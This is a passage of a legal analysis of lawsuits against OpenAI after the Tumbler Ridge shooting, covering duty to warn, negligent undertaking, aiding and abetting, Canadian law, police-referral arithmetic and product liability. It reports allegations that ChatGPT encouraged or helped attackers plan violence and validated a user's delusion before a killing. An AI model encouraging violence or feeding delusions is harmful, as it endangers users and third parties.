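If the category is every company whose software detects violent conversations, the burden is enormous and OpenAI has a good case for an exemption. It could cite *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee workers carrying Covid-19 home but refused to make them liable to the workers' households, because it feared the cost to employers and a flood of lawsuits.

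The duty could instead apply only to companies whose own trained reviewers have read a user's conversations, concluded that the user is a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the police. That group is much smaller, and the duty would burden it much less because these companies have already done the work of identifying the threat. The plaintiffs will want this narrower version, and if their allegations about the reviewers are true, I think it better describes what happened. Its disadvantage for them is that the whole duty would then depend on an internal recommendation that OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

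### Whether reviewing chats was an undertaking to protect the public

The plaintiffs could also avoid the usual rule by arguing negligent undertaking, under which a person who had no duty to help can still be liable for helping carelessly. For example, a swimmer who starts towing someone to shore and carelessly lets go in deeper water can't use the fact that they could have stayed on the beach as a defence.

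For a company that takes on a safety task, *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998) gives the California test. The company must have undertaken to provide a service to someone else, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third persons. It must have carried out the service without reasonable care, and physical harm must have resulted. In addition, the plaintiff has to prove one of the following:

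- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The company had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims.
- The harm occurred because somebody relied on the company's service.

The argument seems to fit this case because nobody required OpenAI to scan conversations for violence, hire people to review them or write criteria for referring them to the police. The criteria are particularly useful to the plaintiffs because OpenAI can enforce its usage policy by closing accounts, so it's hard to see why it would have a procedure for calling the police except to protect people outside the company.

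OpenAI can argue that policing its own service was not a service to anyone else, and that if it undertook anything, it undertook only to refer users who met its threshold. In *Artiglio*, the court held that Dow Chemical's research on silicone safety for a related company did not make it responsible for the safety of that company's breast implants. A company is responsible only for the task it took on, even if doing more might have prevented the harm. The plaintiffs would answer that the shooter met the threshold, or at least that careful reviewers would have found that she did.

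I expect the remaining conditions to be harder to meet. One is that OpenAI increased the risk. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was hurt at an intersection where a developer had agreed to install traffic lights but hadn't yet done so. The California Supreme Court held that the developer hadn't increased the risk, because it had only left the existing danger in place. OpenAI will say that the shooter was no more dangerous after its review than before.

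The plaintiffs could reply that banning the shooter without telling the police was worse than doing nothing. The ban let her know that someone had noticed her, while the RCMP still knew nothing. If that made her more careful about what she showed people, it could have made her harder to stop. This argument needs evidence that her behaviour changed, and the reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban from her second account suggest she wasn't being very careful there.

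Reliance would be almost as hard to prove. Neither the residents of Tumbler Ridge nor the RCMP knew that OpenAI was watching the shooter, so they couldn't have taken fewer precautions because of it. A reviewer might have relied on the company by leaving it to call the police instead of calling privately, but there is nothing in the coverage about anyone considering a private call.

As for taking over someone else's duty, the obvious candidate is the police, and OpenAI never agreed to do their job.

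If companies owe a duty only when they read conversations, they can reduce their legal risk by reading fewer. A court that wants to prevent attacks may be reluctant to create that incentive. But the same policy objection applies to every kind of negligent undertaking, and courts have kept the doctrine anyway.

### When ChatGPT's replies are the wrong

The plaintiffs could establish a duty more easily if they showed that OpenAI helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument because the station's contest had created the risk.

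If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped her to plan, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger, and that claim doesn't require a special relationship. They can also argue that OpenAI should therefore have called the police, because someone who has contributed to a danger, even innocently, should take reasonable steps to stop it once they realise what they have done. This could be the province's best way of joining the two parts of its case. But the argument applies to the June decision only if ChatGPT had already contributed to the danger by then, and most of the worst replies reported by *Mother Jones* have no clear date.

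OpenAI can cite a federal appeals decision, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), against *Weirum*. A man had died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he found through a social website. His mother argued that the site's recommendations and notifications had helped bring them together. The court held that these features did not create the risk, because they worked the same way for any subject, and that the company therefore owed no duty of care.

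Unlike that website, which passed along what its users had written, ChatGPT composed its own replies to the shooter. I expect Corley to notice the difference. It still wouldn't prove that the replies increased the danger, and OpenAI could cite 1,800 refusals to argue that they didn't.

### Why the private suits add entrustment

The private suits also plead negligent entrustment. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant supplied something to a person it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously, and that this use caused the harm. The standard example is lending a car to an obviously drunk friend who then hits someone. The lender was careless to hand over the keys.

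This theory is attractive because supplying ChatGPT is an act, so the families don't have to begin by explaining why OpenAI should have protected them from a stranger. But it fits the shooter's first account badly, because OpenAI took ChatGPT away from her when its reviewers learned what she was writing, much as a careful lender would take back a car from an unsafe driver.

The shooter's second ChatGPT account is a more promising basis for the families' case, because OpenAI had already banned her. OpenAI says it didn't know she had returned, but the families can argue that it should have known.

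Even then, the families would have to show that the shooter's use of ChatGPT contributed to the shooting, perhaps by helping her plan it, because she did not injure anyone with ChatGPT the way a drunk driver injures someone with a car. If they showed that, entrustment would add little to their other claims about ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may also object that the doctrine covers physical things like cars and guns, not access to an online service.

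### What aiding and abetting requires

Aiding and abetting also requires an act. Under California law, the defendant must actually know of the specific wrong and substantially help or encourage it. Showing that OpenAI should have known of the wrong is enough for negligence, but not for aiding and abetting. A California appeals court held in *Fiol v. Doellstedt* (1996) that knowing about a wrong and failing to stop it is not enough either.

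To succeed on this claim, the families must show that OpenAI helped the shooter while knowing what she was going to do. Its failure to call the police is not enough on its own.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how demanding that can be. Relatives of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They said the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, which did not amount to "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack. The more remote the help was from the attack, the more the plaintiffs needed to show that the companies meant to assist it.

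In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so the ruling doesn't control a claim under California law. But the Court drew on ordinary principles of aiding and abetting, and Corley will probably find the decision hard to ignore. In 2025 the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court thought Mexico had alleged indifference at most.

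The families have a better argument about assistance than the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* did. ChatGPT allegedly wrote responses for the shooter, and if any of them contained useful advice about an attack, that is much closer to helping than Twitter's hosting of Islamic State posts was.

The families need to show that OpenAI knew about the shooter while it was assisting her, which is difficult mainly because of the timing. OpenAI's employees knew about her in June 2025, and the company then stopped serving her. It later served her again through a second account, but says no employee knew who she was. The families could argue that ChatGPT "knew" what she had typed and that OpenAI therefore did too. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, and extending that to software would be a large step. Evidence that someone at OpenAI had read a flag on the second account would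 help the families far more.

Even if the reviewers concluded in June that the shooter posed a credible threat, as alleged, they would have thought only that she might attack people. That might not be enough for aiding and abetting, which requires something closer to knowing that she would.

An aiding-and-abetting claim in one AI case has survived *Taamneh* at an early stage. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, whose chatbots her teenage son had used before his suicide. She alleged that Google's own research had identified the dangers and that Google supplied computing services suited to Character Technologies' particular needs. Unlike Twitter's services, these were not open to the general public.

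That reasoning helps the Tumbler Ridge families less than it may seem. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, so OpenAI can argue that the shooter got the same service as everybody else. The families would answer that ChatGPT writes each reply for a particular user. Also, the Florida case was about one company helping another sell an allegedly defective product, which is quite different from helping a user kill people.

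### The Canadian test

A judge in British Columbia would approach the question of duty differently, and Corley might have to as well if she decides that the province's law governs the question. Lee writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that Canadian law can require a defendant who creates or controls a source of danger to warn the people it foreseeably puts at risk. Lee adds that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes that duty.

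Canadian courts use a two-stage test, known as Anns/Cooper, to decide whether a duty exists in a new kind of claim. The name comes from an English case and *Cooper v. Hobart*, the 2001 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada restated the test. The plaintiff must first show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the parties' relationship was close enough to make a duty fair, a requirement lawyers call proximity. The judge then considers whether wider policy concerns, such as unlimited liability, are a reason not to impose one anyway.

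*Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) applied this to a failure to protect someone from a third person. A guest left a private party drunk, drove into another car and paralysed a teenager, Zoe Childs. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty. It described three situations in which people have had a duty to act for someone else's safety: when they have drawn others into a danger that they created or control; when they supervise someone vulnerable, as a parent or teacher does; and when they hold a public role or run a business that carries responsibilities to the public, like a bar that serves alcohol.

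OpenAI looks more like the bar than the party hosts. It makes money from its users, sets rules for them and employs people to watch for trouble. But a bar has a duty to act because the alcohol it sells makes its customers dangerous drivers. For the comparison to hold, the plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous, or that monitoring her was enough to give OpenAI some responsibility to the public.

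In *Rankin v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers stole a car from a garage that had left it unlocked with the keys inside. They crashed, and one of them suffered a severe brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed him no duty. The garage could have foreseen a theft, but the evidence didn't show that it should have foreseen someone getting hurt in a stolen car. The majority also did not accept that running a business near a danger automatically creates a duty to guard against it.

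OpenAI has a weaker argument on foreseeability than the garage did, because its reviewers were looking for violence against people, the kind of harm that occurred. Proximity is harder for the plaintiffs to prove, because OpenAI had no dealings with the victims and may not have known which town they lived in.

A less famous case may be more useful to the plaintiffs. In 1992, a striking miner planted a bomb in a gold mine at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, and killed nine men. Their families sued several parties, including the security firm guarding the mine and the territorial government, which regulated its safety. In *Fullowka v. Pinkerton's* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada held that both owed the miners a duty of care, even though someone else had committed the murders. The families still lost, because the firm and the government had taken reasonable care. OpenAI would point out that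 the firm had been hired to guard the mine and the miners relied on it, a much closer relationship than any between OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge.

Canadian law may also be less strict about requiring a named victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man told a psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in a poor district of Vancouver. The interview was confidential because his lawyer had arranged it. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose what he had learned, partly because the danger was to an identifiable, though fairly large, group. But the Court left open whether a professional is ever required to break confidence. It also looked for an imminent danger, a point OpenAI would certainly raise.

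I suspect the duty argument is slightly easier for the plaintiffs in British Columbia than in California, because British Columbia has no equivalent of *Thompson* and no statute limiting a therapist's duty. If so, the British Columbia court OpenAI is asking for could be somewhat worse for it on duty and a good deal better on damages. The argument is hard in both countries, and a Canadian judge would have at least as much room as a California judge to reject it on policy grounds.

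### No ruling yet on people harmed by a chatbot's user

Several judges have dealt with related lawsuits against OpenAI, but no ruling reported by early December 2026 decides whether the company owed a duty to someone a user hurt.

The killing of Suzanne Adams in August 2025 has come closest to producing one. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in the federal court in San Francisco where the Tumbler Ridge cases are pending.

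OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's federal case because of the mother's state case. He refused on 13 April 2026. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* summarises the reason as "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling dealt with overlapping lawsuits and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused her son's by encouraging self-harm. A win for a user's family therefore wouldn't automatically help people the user attacked. For the same reason, most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are of limited use to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

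On the same day, a state judge in San Francisco did order OpenAI to act for a third person's benefit. A woman had sued the company, alleging that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order is only mildly encouraging for plaintiffs, because it was temporary, OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the woman was asking for protection from a man she could name. She was an identifiable victim, which the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may lack.

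The Florida State University case has the most similar facts. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on carrying out the attack, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. In October, Joshi was still filing arguments against OpenAI's motion to dismiss, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No decision has been reported since.

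A ruling for Joshi would get a lot of attention, but Corley could fairly treat it as weak guidance. Florida's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a "foreseeable zone of risk", a starting point more favorable to plaintiffs than *Brown*. Her case is also mainly about what ChatGPT told the gunman. A judge could find that OpenAI owed a duty not to give such advice without deciding whether it had to call anyone.

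The lawsuit by Adams's estate may matter more, because it is in California's own courts and concerns someone a user killed. It is now grouped with about a dozen other suits against OpenAI before one state judge, and the grouping order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists it under the bank's name. The estate's lawyers are from Jay Edelson's firm, which also represents the Tumbler Ridge families. If a California appeals court rules on duty in that case, federal judges will normally have to follow the ruling unless they have good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. But the estate lacks the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' best fact, since nothing in the reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI had read Soelberg's conversations before he killed his mother.

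## How a duty to report dangerous users would work in practice

How many people chatbot companies would report to the police depends on what triggers the duty. If a software alert were enough, police would get reports on a great many harmless people. The province needs only a narrower duty, which would begin after trained staff had judged a user dangerous and would produce far fewer reports. Most objections to reporting are objections to the broader duty.

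### From a flag to a phone call

O'Leary described a process in which an automated flag led to human review. OpenAI could ban a user for violating its usage policy, but a police referral had to meet a higher threshold, so the company could ban someone over violent content without telling the police.

The software may have flagged her more than once. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to federal ministers, says it did so "multiple times" that month. The memo repeats information made public the week before, so it isn't independent evidence.

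OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process more fully. Reviewers look at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which rates the risk using "structured criteria". If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

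OpenAI published this description on 28 April 2026, ten months after it banned the shooter and the day before the families sued in California. It doesn't show that reviewers in June 2025 read as widely or followed the same steps.

### What OpenAI has changed

The most important change is the looser standard for referrals. O'Leary wrote that under this standard, OpenAI would now report the shooter's first account. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that Global News had asked OpenAI exactly when it made the changes, and that the company had not answered similar questions the day before. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the software should be.

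It's less clear what happened to the accounts OpenAI had already banned. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said the company would review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard to the RCMP. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. If the old standard missed the shooter, it may have missed others, and reviewing old cases is the obvious way to find them.

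OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

The company also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser standard has led to more referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by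 country.

A Florida case gives some idea of what a referral can do. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man who had told ChatGPT about plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites *USA Today*. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. The woman had kept screenshots of his harassment, so police had evidence besides the chats. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

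In the other case, Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals help to disrupt violent plots, which is premature while the man contests the accusation.

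In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies protects some privacy, but it also removes context that could help the user, such as ChatGPT asking for the next scene of a story just before the user sent a violent message.

Other companies also make these decisions for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two conversations to police within six weeks, one of them from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company had published no threshold for either referral. Google's general policy on user data allows but does not require it to give information to a government agency to prevent a death or serious injury, and mentions school shootings as an example.

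### The arithmetic of false alarms

The main practical objection to broad reporting is that very few people are planning an attack, so even a good filter mostly flags people who aren't.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company's software correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then read all the flagged accounts and keep 90 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false ones.

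| Stage (illustrative numbers) | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software | 90 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 81 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

If the company reported everyone its software flagged, fewer than one report in a thousand would identify an attacker. Human review would make the reports much more accurate, but 12 of every 13 people reported would still be harmless, and 19 of the 100 attackers would go unreported.

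The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 10 users were planning an attack, reviewers would report about eight of them along with the same 1,000 harmless people, and about one report in 125 would identify someone planning an attack. The ratio would be the same with 100 attackers if reviewers reported 10 percent of the wrongly flagged users instead of 1 percent.

The work could also be much greater than it appears from the table. Reading 100,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take about nine full-time employees a year, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. But software checks messages as they come in, and if it wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of a billion messages a day, the company would get 100,000 false alarms every day and need about 2,000 reviewers.

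Real filters can do much better than one in a thousand on some tasks. OpenAI has released a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse, and one company that tested it said a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the tool would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing one while finding about as much abuse. But violent messages are harder to judge than images. A reviewer can usually tell whether a picture shows abuse, but often can't tell whether the author of a violent message means it.

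### An account that reviewers had already read

This objection is much weaker against the province's claim, which does not require OpenAI to report everyone its software flags. The province is suing over one account that the software had flagged and that trained staff had read and allegedly wanted to report. In the example, about 1,081 people would remain after staff review, and about one in 13 of them would be planning an attack. Those odds easily justify a phone call when the possible harm is a mass killing, even though most of the calls would turn out to be unnecessary.

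OpenAI says its current standard would catch the shooter's first account, and it made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter under that standard. A standard broad enough to include her has therefore not overwhelmed the police with reports. This helps the province because it makes it hard to argue that reporting accounts like hers is impractical, though it doesn't show that the referrals were accurate.

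OpenAI can still fairly reply that the shooter's account stands out now because of what she did later. In June 2025, it may have been one of many accounts that worried someone, and a judge should consider what would happen if the company reported all of them. The allegation that reviewers recommended reporting the account is also unproved. If reviewers disagreed, the account was closer to the large group of ambiguous cases where false alarms are the main problem.

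OpenAI's records could settle much of this by showing how many accounts its reviewers recommended reporting in 2025 and how often leaders refused. Accepting the refused recommendations would have been almost no burden if there were five that year, but if there were 5,000, OpenAI could more plausibly say that its reviewers were recommending too many.

### How well anyone can predict an attack

Many attackers tell somebody beforehand, which threat researchers call "leakage". The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks for a 2002 report and found that in 81 percent of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning it. In 2021, Jillian Peterson and colleagues found that of 170 people who had carried out mass public shootings in the United States since 1966, just under half had revealed their plans. The attacks in both studies happened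 before ChatGPT existed, so the results don't show how many attackers would confide in a chatbot.

These studies also look back from people who attacked, so they don't show how likely someone who writes a threatening message is to attack, which is what a reviewer has to judge. Most people who make threats never attack anyone, even if most attackers leak their plans. In a study published in 2004, Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested a threat assessment method on 188 student threats in Virginia schools. School staff classed about 70 percent as passing remarks, such as something said in anger, and principals later knew of no threat that a student had carried out. The staff may have prevented some violence, but probably few of these students would have attacked anyone.

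Formal risk assessment does better than guessing, but it is still often wrong. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results for nearly 25,000 people who had been professionally assessed with standard tools for their risk of offending. Of those rated moderate or high risk for violence, 41 percent went on to commit a violent offence. Many were psychiatric patients or prisoners, among whom violence is far more common than among ChatGPT users. Their assessors could often use interviews and criminal records, while OpenAI's reviewers had only what a user had typed.

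It would therefore be unreasonable to expect OpenAI's staff to know that the shooter would attack a school, but their limited knowledge is also a good reason to tell somebody who can find out more. Threat assessment professionals generally see their job as preventing violence, not forecasting it, and they collect information from several sources to do so. Unlike OpenAI, a police officer can speak to a user's family and school and check whether the person has access to weapons.

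### The case against reporting more users

People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't say aloud, and many would be horrified if a stranger read them, let alone a police officer. Soon after the shooting, reports suggested that Solomon might press companies to report more private chats. Many people saw online harms legislation as the obvious way to do this, but Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed using it to regulate chatbots (*Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist, 2026).

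Companies are more likely to over-report if the law punishes them for missing someone but not for reporting the wrong person. An employee with an ambiguous conversation would then have good reason to send it to the police. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes this argument about Canada's proposed law, which has penalties of up to 3 percent of a company's gross global revenue. That incentive could also affect what people feel able to write. A novelist or a student researching an old massacre might avoid the subject if a software mistake could bring police to their home.

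A police visit can also do serious harm. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a visit to check on her wellbeing. Deaths like hers are rare, but anyone judging a policy that sends officers to a thousand harmless people, some of them in distress, has to consider that risk.

People might also stop asking for help, and there is some evidence for this from therapists. Griffin Edwards, an economist, compared US states before and after they required therapists to warn about dangerous patients. In a 2014 paper, he estimated that mandatory duties had increased homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients confided less or therapists avoided the riskiest ones. Crime changes for many reasons, so one study comparing states doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that a reporting duty can cause deaths as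 well as prevent them.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, fears that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to those who need them, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

The best reply to the privacy objection is that OpenAI already scans conversations and has employees read some of them. A duty to report that begins after this review would not expose users' messages to any more software or staff. The police would learn about the small number of people whom staff already consider dangerous, which is a real loss of privacy, but most users' conversations would stay as private as they are now.

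The argument about distressed users is harder to answer. The comparison with therapy is imperfect, because a therapist can treat someone, which may lower the danger, while ChatGPT allegedly made the shooter worse. But a user who stops confiding in ChatGPT may not turn to a therapist instead.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, supports mandatory reporting because he doesn't trust companies to decide for themselves. He told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from the technology. Marple left OpenAI before the June 2025 decision, so he can't say what happened in this case. His general point still stands, because OpenAI can now tighten its standard at any time and outsiders might not notice.

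A company also has choices short of calling the police. For teenagers, OpenAI may alert a parent when reviewers find signs of acute distress, and in April it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact. Canadian officials reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Outside experts could reduce false alarms and would have less reason to protect the company's image, but they would have to read users' private conversations and assess them quickly.

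### Where legislation stands

Canada's main proposal is Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), companies that run regulated chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful content and adopt measures to ensure "intervention in crisis situations". A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

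The bill's official summary doesn't mention a duty to tell the police about a dangerous user. The crisis measures would cover violence as well as suicide and self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), but intervening could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the RCMP. The bill provides for regulations on emergency measures, so the government may decide what companies must do only after Parliament has voted. Another clause is headed "Proactive search of content not required", which suggests the bill isn't meant to force companies to scan everything.

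The bill must pass both houses of Parliament, and the government would then choose when to bring it into force. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill. A few days before Carney spoke, Niki Sharma said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026). A province can't change the Code itself because criminal law is a federal matter.

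In 2025, California passed two laws that impose related duties on AI companies. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. It doesn't require companies to report users who may attack someone else. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it deals with dangers such as stolen models and loss of control over an AI system.

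The closest US model for mandatory reporting is the federal law on child sexual abuse images. Online services that learn of such material must report it to a national clearing house, though they don't have to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That works out at roughly 300 times the rate at which it referred potentially violent users to police that summer.

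A similar law on threats would have to define much more clearly what companies must report. If it covered only explicit threats against a named person, it might miss someone like the shooter. If it covered anyone who might be dangerous, companies afraid of penalties could send police tens of thousands of reports, and officers would have to work out which ones mattered.

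## Whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its design was defective

The plaintiffs can also sue over ChatGPT itself, whether or not OpenAI had a duty to call the police. They would argue that OpenAI released a dangerous product that made the shooter more likely or better able to attack. If a court agrees that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

California's Supreme Court adopted this rule, strict product liability, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if it took all reasonable care. It thought manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people injured are usually powerless to protect themselves.

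The rule covers products but not services, so a client who sues a lawyer over bad advice has to prove negligence. When a business provides both, courts have to decide which matters more. In 1985 the same court held that pharmacists mainly provide a service, so a patient harmed by a prescription drug can't hold the pharmacist strictly liable for a defect in it.

ChatGPT also has features of both a product and a service. It resembles a product in that OpenAI offers much the same software to more than a billion people, who can't inspect it for defects. But OpenAI runs the software on its own computers rather than handing it over, changes it often and monitors how people use it, which looks more like a service. The monitoring is slightly awkward for the plaintiffs, because their argument about the call to the police stresses how closely OpenAI was watching.

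### What the province itself pleads

The private suits clearly plead product liability. Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed the April suits, lists it among their claims, along with a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows court orders and the return of money but not damages.

It is less clear what the province pleads. In July, the Government of British Columbia said its planned lawsuit was about the failure to notify police, and did not mention ChatGPT's design. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) also treats product liability as the families' theory and the recovery of public costs as the province's.

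By September, the province had added the unsafe-design claim that TechSpot reported. The province calls ChatGPT a "product" twice in the passages of its complaint that Weichel quoted. But a plaintiff can use that word while claiming only that OpenAI designed ChatGPT negligently, and no report says the province pleads strict liability or a failure to warn users. The province has since amended its complaint, so its claims may have changed.

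### Why a court might say ChatGPT isn't a product

OpenAI's best precedent is probably *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The federal appeals court for the western states held that strict liability could apply to a book as a physical object but not to the ideas in it. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage authors and publishers from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate.

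If ChatGPT's replies are like the text of that book, the strict liability claim over them fails. But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It added that software might also be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed."

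The plaintiffs can use that remark to argue that ChatGPT failed to yield the intended result whenever it fulfilled a violent request that OpenAI had designed it to refuse. Still, the court mentioned software only in passing and may have been thinking of programs that get a calculation wrong. The right reply to a disturbed user is much harder to specify than the right answer to a calculation.

The facts of *James v. Meow Media* (2002) are closer to Tumbler Ridge. A 14-year-old killed three students at a high school in Kentucky, and the victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. Another federal appeals court held that the ideas and images in this material were not products and that the companies owed the victims no duty of care.

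But those companies had made the same material for everyone. ChatGPT writes its replies for one user, based on what that user has typed, and the conversation can go on for months. A mushroom guide's author couldn't adapt the book to a reader who was becoming dangerous. This difference doesn't make ChatGPT's words a product, but it is a good reason to treat a chatbot differently from a book.

### Separating the design from the words

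*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) offers the plaintiffs a way around *Winter*. The Florida case concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character Technologies' chatbots. The company argued that strict liability didn't apply because its app was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge let the claim proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, but not where it was in the app's ideas or expression.

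This distinction works well for some features. The boy's mother could describe the app's alleged failure to check users' ages as a defect without quoting any messages. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that is too agreeable, because the developer's decision to reward agreeable answers in training is part of the design, but the resulting harm reaches the user entirely through the chatbot's words.

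The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will need to show that ChatGPT tends to validate angry or distressed users and that OpenAI could have trained it not to. One awful reply to the shooter looks more like content than design. A single user's logs can't prove a tendency by themselves, so the plaintiffs would also need OpenAI's test results, which they could get only in discovery.

Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits but thought early wins like it might offer plaintiffs "false hope". His caution is reasonable, because the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss under Florida law, so her ruling doesn't bind Corley. The case also never reached a jury, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

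### What other courts have decided

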